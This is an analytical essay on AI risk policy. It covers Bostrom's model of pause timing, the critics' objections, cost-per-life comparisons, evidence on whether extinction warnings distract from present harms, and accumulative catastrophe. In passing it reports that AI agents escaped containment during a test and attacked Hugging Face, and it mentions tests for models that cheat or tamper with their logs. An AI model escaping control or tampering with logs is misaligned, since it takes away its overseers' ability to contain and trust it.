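In Bostrom's basic model, an immediate launch is best if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. If people care 3% less about each successive year of their lives, the best delay becomes 29 years, because most of the 1,400 years no longer count for much. But if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best again. Reasonable inputs could therefore support either a long pause or none.

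Bostrom would move quickly towards AGI and then pause for a few months or years before wide release, because he expects researchers to make the fastest progress on safety once they have the finished system to study. He would let test results decide the length of the pause, so developers would keep working on the system if it kept failing and release it sooner if it kept passing.

That plan assumes the system stays contained during the pause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, well before any decision to release them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this kind of danger in its simplest model, where another month of research is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from the rest of development by more than the risk the laboratory runs while paused. A late pause therefore needs good containment, and OpenAI's containment in July was poor.

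Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret or military projects, governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the rules, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### What the critics say is missing

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), was dismayed by Bostrom's paper, partly because Bostrom had influenced him so much. His main objection is about consent, which he notes Bostrom doesn't discuss. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but whoever launches a superintelligence makes the decision for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

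The objection is stronger because people's interests differ. Bostrom acknowledges that old, ill or poor people have less to lose from an early launch than young, comfortable people. He treats this as a reason to hurry, since many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off. But a 10-year-old who expects 70 more years has a good reason to refuse a gamble that suits a dying man of 85, and averaging their remaining years gives neither of them a say. Bostrom replied in the forum discussion that we can study how a choice would affect various interests without settling who should make it. That is true, but the comparison with surgery makes the gamble seem more acceptable than it is, because we usually picture a patient who has agreed.

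A second group of objections concerns what living people want. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Bostrom answered that people also care about their parents, who need a cure soon, and that this is a reason to develop superintelligence sooner. He said the wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis, which he hasn't done. He also said that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth and was working out the consequences of one part of a complicated ethics.

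Another reader thought the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to bet everything on slim chances of immortality. Someone else replied that most people show little concern for the distant future in practice, and cited a survey in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Each could be right about some people. If billions of people have even a weak preference for humanity's survival, that would lower the risk acceptable under Bostrom's method.

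Other readers noticed that the worst outcome in the model is death. If a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, kept everyone else in permanent servitude, the loss could be greater than the 40 years of life at stake in the calculation.

The most practical objection is that medicine might improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that good treatments for ageing would justify a much longer wait, but he gives no probability that they will arrive. Narrower AI already has some measurable benefits. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. These figures measure detection rather than lives saved, and better screening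 is far from ending disease. But a pause on superintelligence wouldn't have to stop hospitals from using tools like this, so not every life that AI could save should be counted as lost to the pause.

### Cost per life saved

A programme can be worth its cost and still be an expensive way to save lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that about $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one person from malaria. At that rate, $7 million, the lowest value Shulman and Thornley give for one American life, could save about 1,400 people.

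If we count people in every country, a 0.1-point fall in the chance of 5 billion deaths saves 5 million lives on average. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would then cost $80,000 a life, or $16,000 with the 0.5-point fall they consider more realistic. To match nets at roughly $5,000 a life, the package would have to lower the risk by 1.6 points, most of the 1.85% risk they think the world faces this decade. The comparison slightly favors nets, because the package would also prevent smaller pandemics and nobody could spend $400 billion on nets at anything like that price.

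The $10 billion for AI is a better test, since it is small enough to compare with real health programmes. The result depends on how far it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people:

| Fall in the risk | Lives saved on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5 million | $2,000 |
| 0.04 points | 2 million | $5,000 |
| 0.002 points | 100,000 | $100,000 |

At 0.04 points, AI work and nets save the same number of lives per dollar. At 0.002 points, the AI work is still worth funding by the American government's usual standards, but a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should buy nets. The same holds between those two figures, so people who argue about whether AI safety is "worth it" may be using different standards.

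The value of a statistical life doesn't affect this comparison, since both programmes save lives. The result depends on how many percentage points the $10 billion would take off the chance that billions of people die, which is unknown. Researchers measured the effect of nets by comparing villages that had them with villages that didn't. AI researchers can test whether a method catches a model that cheats or tampers with its logs, but they have no way yet to calculate from a success in those tests how much that chance would change.

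## Whether attention to future catastrophe takes from work on present harms

The distraction argument is the claim that attention to future AI catastrophe draws effort away from present harms. Many critics think attention is limited in the way money is. A donor who gives $5,000 to AI safety can't also spend it on mosquito nets. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reported a version of this argument from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school.

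The claim that attention to future catastrophe takes from work on present harms is about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it. Researchers can't observe the past three years without the Statement on AI Risk, but they can check whether people who read about extinction care less about bias, and whether newspapers, legislatures and foundations neglected present harms after the warnings spread. The answers could differ for individuals and institutions, since a voter can worry about both problems more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both at once.

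### What extinction headlines do to people's worries

The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

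In each experiment, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

In February, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked about likelihood and impact separately, and in June they asked all three questions. The table gives the effect, in points, of the extinction headlines on ratings of present harms. A dash means there is no reported result.

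| Rating of present harms | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative. Only one of the seven is, and most are too small to distinguish from chance. The headlines did raise readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both February and June.

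In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and we would expect three or four of that many to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone, so they adjusted for the number of tests. The adjusted figure for this result was 5.1%, just above the threshold. Such a narrow miss is a poor reason to dismiss the result. A better reason is that the June experiment, with more people answering more questions each, found a slight rise instead. But the June participants were all American, so a real effect on British readers remains possible.

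Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is odd if an existential catastrophe would kill everyone. A ten-point scale may be too short to show such a difference, and if so, it might also miss some kinds of distraction.

The larger problem is that participants can rate every harm highly, whereas a committee with 20 days for hearings has to divide that time among them. Participants also answered right after seeing five headlines, rather than after three years of news. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the human qualities people see in chatbots, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who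 argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

Arvind Narayanan, who is skeptical of the extinction scenario, used to accept the distraction argument. When the Zurich results came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was also wrong about the coalitions that influence policy, because people who campaign on present harms and people who campaign on catastrophe had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were unwilling to work together.

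### What newspapers cover and what moves readers

Existential risks have received a small share of the news coverage of AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. This period includes the months around the Statement. About half of the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and election lies, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% covered existential risks.

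These figures are approximate. The articles were sorted by GPT-4o, an AI model. When the team checked it against 1,060 examples sorted by people, it had put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. The sample also leaves out paywalled articles and those in languages other than English. A total for nearly three years could also hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction pushed other AI stories off the front page. Still, errors of this size couldn't explain the gap between 7% and "all the attention".

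A newspaper's coverage also depends on its politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries over the same period, found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about its social, economic and environmental effects.

Some campaigners who fear extinction have concluded that warning about it is a bad way to get attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They also report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letter and the Statement, then rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots.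 They recommend campaigning on everyday harms to build public demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk.

Fortune (2026) suggests that existing public anger about AI helped Jacob Coxon's resignation go viral. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, there was no public backlash against AI for his warning to build on. By September 2026, many people were already angry about data centres. This explanation is plausible, though the Hugging Face break-in may have contributed as much to the attention Coxon received.

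So anger about present harms may instead win an audience for warnings about future ones. People who put present harms first might still object, because campaigners who use a teenager's death to win support for rules on superintelligence could lose interest in the family once they have the rules.

### Whether the warnings enriched the companies

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. For each alleged effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take effort from present harms. One of the seven authors works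 for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in this dispute.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused this growth. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. The timing gives this explanation some support, since Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, in January 2023, two months before the open letter and four before the Statement.

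Marcus argues the opposite in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He thinks people who loudly warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but gave the companies free publicity. In his account, this made the companies rich and powerful, helped persuade the White House that their models were vital to the nation, and drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography. He describes how this happened but offers no data.

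Marcus's charge also applies mostly to predictions of short timelines, not to warnings of extinction. The forecast that AGI is close might well excite investors, but they also heard it from people who expected AGI to be wonderful. A forecast that AGI would arrive in 2070 and kill everyone would give them little reason to buy shares.

Firmer evidence supports a charge in Salon (2024) that people who feared extinction did more than anyone else to start the AI race, partly by helping to found the companies. Concern about AI risk led Open Philanthropy to give OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations devoted to existential risk, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Fear of AI clearly helped these two companies early on, but it is harder to show that it enlarged the whole industry. Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, the design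 behind modern chatbots, and later investors put in far more money for ordinary commercial reasons.

Researchers could get better evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe attract investment in AI. They could check whether AI companies' shares tend to rise, compared with the rest of the market, in the days after a prominent warning. They could show professional investors the same business plan with and without a founder's warning about extinction, and compare their offers. Emails and investment memos disclosed in lawsuits might show what investors were thinking. The critics would still have to show that the extra money reduced work on present harms. It could have increased that work, since a bigger industry has more users, more victims and more lawsuits.

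The claim about executives has a similar weakness. AI executives do have a lot of influence, but so did tobacco and oil executives, who got theirs from money. AI executives therefore didn't need to talk about extinction to be powerful, though doing so may still have brought them extra invitations to speak. Swoboda and colleagues add that many people who signed the Statement had no company to protect.

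Swoboda and colleagues rely on two anecdotes when considering whether companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called inaccurate and biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's agreements discouraged staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company would be unlikely to do that if it wanted everyone to discuss those risks. But Google was responding to a scandal, and a company can hide its own safety problems while its chief executive talks about superintelligence. A count of what companies tell legislators, in public and in private, would be better evidence.

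### Laws, enforcement and grants

The distraction argument's clearest prediction is about legislation, and so far it has mostly been wrong. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first big American AI policy after the Statement, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers.

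Much of their other evidence comes from Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and examined what changed during 2023. Grants to groups concerned with present harms continued. The Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021, and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

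Grunewald also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for 14 related people, organisations and topics. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, seemed to rise with interest in existential risk, while interest in copyright seemed to fall. He accounted for changes in general interest in AI but assumed that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which he admits isn't true.

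Some of his evidence, however, suggested that attention to future catastrophe does take from work on present harms. At the international summit in Britain in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work.

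The record since then is mixed, but it doesn't look like a steady loss for present harms:

- In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including ones made with AI.
- In September 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring developers of the largest models to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.
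- In October 2025 ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI, which covers work, education, democracy and other concerns of the present.
- In May 2026 a commentary that Marcus co-wrote, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, put the number of AI bills in the United States at 1,200.
- In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to ordinary users.

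None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the extinction warnings. The number of bills is the weakest evidence, because most bills never become law and the total doesn't show what they were about. But people who think the warnings crowded out everything else have to explain why present harms kept attracting laws, money and lawsuits.

The worst setbacks for work on present harms came from the Trump administration, which objected to that work on political grounds, not because it preferred research on superintelligence. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, removing both its provisions on bias and its testing requirements for powerful models. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, cancelled grants for work on misinformation and diversity.

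Britain provides a better example for the critics. In February 2025 its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if "safety" means only preventing catastrophe, researchers studying present systems have to show that their work also reduces catastrophic risk, and companies can advertise their safety work while resisting useful regulation. However, the renamed institute also took on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, and ministers justified the change mainly on national security grounds. Fear of extinction was therefore at most part of the reason for excluding bias and freedom of speech.

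Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) similarly complain in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that researchers study misuse and existential risk while neglecting workers' livelihoods. They cite a study that found a 21% fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release. Even if they are right, a researcher who stopped studying rogue AI might not study workers' livelihoods instead. Likewise, a donor who moves a million dollars from mosquito nets to AI safety takes nothing from people who study biased software.

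### Where the remedies overlap and where they conflict

Brauner and Chan argued in 2023 that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. Legal liability is the best example, because a company that must pay for the harm its products cause has a reason to test them, whether the danger is a chatbot that encourages suicide or an agent that breaks into other people's computers. The eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI includes both kinds of complaint. But liability can help to prevent extinction only by making companies more careful about smaller dangers first.

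Incident reporting also serves both concerns, but in practice the reports go to separate offices. California's law on large models requires developers to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Starting in 2027, the state's chatbot law will require companies to report each year to its suicide prevention office. A single office whose staff understood both concerns might notice that the same fault, such as a model's tendency to please its user, had led to very different incidents.

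Testing for future catastrophe and testing for present harms overlap only partly. Both benefit from giving outside evaluators access to a model and from tools for seeing how it reaches its answers. But a test of whether a model will help make a pathogen won't show whether it rejects too many Black applicants for loans. Someone has to pay for each test, and if a law requires only the first, the second will be voluntary.

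Lawmakers' time is limited too, but the two camps have sometimes saved it by acting together. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of a larger bill. Children's safety groups and groups that worry about catastrophe both opposed the freeze, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The two camps' interests would conflict if a federal bill set strict rules for catastrophic risks in exchange for overriding state laws on chatbots and biased software. One camp could then get what it wanted by setting back the other.

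People who focus on present harms and people who focus on future catastrophe already disagree about whether companies should publish their models' weights. Open release lets independent researchers look for bias, allows small companies and poorer countries to adapt the technology, and weakens the hold of a few large firms. Hazra and colleagues compare closed development to rent-seeking, in which firms profit by manipulating the rules rather than making something useful. But a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, and users can remove the safeguards. Those risks could outweigh every other consideration for someone who fears an engineered pandemic. People also use open models to make sexual images of classmates and colleagues, so the conflict isn't purely between present and future.

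Swoboda and colleagues concede a smaller conflict over training data. Someone worried about discrimination might want developers to spend their effort removing biased and abusive text, while someone worried about superintelligence might expect that to achieve nothing. The conflict over privacy is larger. To catch a user trying to design a virus, a company has to monitor what people type. The Habib family's complaint that nobody raised the alarm about their son also implies some monitoring. People who fear surveillance have reasons to object to both kinds of monitoring.

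### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate problems. In the usual scenario, which she calls decisive, a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster that ends or permanently cripples humanity. In her alternative, the accumulative scenario, many smaller harms gradually weaken the institutions people rely on, until a shock that people would once have survived causes a collapse from which they never recover.

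Her example is set in 2040, when fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other riot instead of cooperating. Countries busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

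A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a society repairs the damage from one crisis before the next. Suppose it faces five crises and has a 1% chance of failing to recover from each. If it repairs the damage every time, its chance of failing at least once is about 5%. If it never repairs the damage, and each crisis doubles the chance of failing in the next, the chances are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, which gives a total of about 28%, even though the crises themselves are no worse. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much widespread deepfakes reduce a country's ability to cope with a blackout.

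One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is better evidence that a crisis could spread worldwide than that it would be permanent. Connections also let countries share vaccines, food and spare parts, and the survivors of even a terrible war might rebuild. Her scenario is therefore more convincing as a route to catastrophe than to extinction. She says there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a sudden catastrophe, but she gives no probability for either.

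If Kasirzadeh is even partly right, someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to work on some present harms. Hinton once said that Gebru's concerns, unlike his own, were not "existentially serious", but Kasirzadeh's argument makes that hard to maintain about surveillance or mass deception. The argument gives less reason to work on harms that don't spread. Robert Williams's arrest was a serious wrong, but it brought no society closer to collapse, and what the police owed him didn't depend on whether it did. A funder who cared about present harms only because they might contribute to a future collapse would pass over many of the people Gebru, Bender and Hanna want to protect.

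Governments face the same choice when they design institutions to oversee AI. Kasirzadeh thinks sudden risks call for central control, with advanced AI monitored internationally much as nuclear material is. For accumulating risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She proposes combining the two. But a central authority with the power to inspect every large computing centre could become a tool of surveillance, which is one of the harms in her scenario. A loose network of regulators might also be too slow to stop a dangerous training run.
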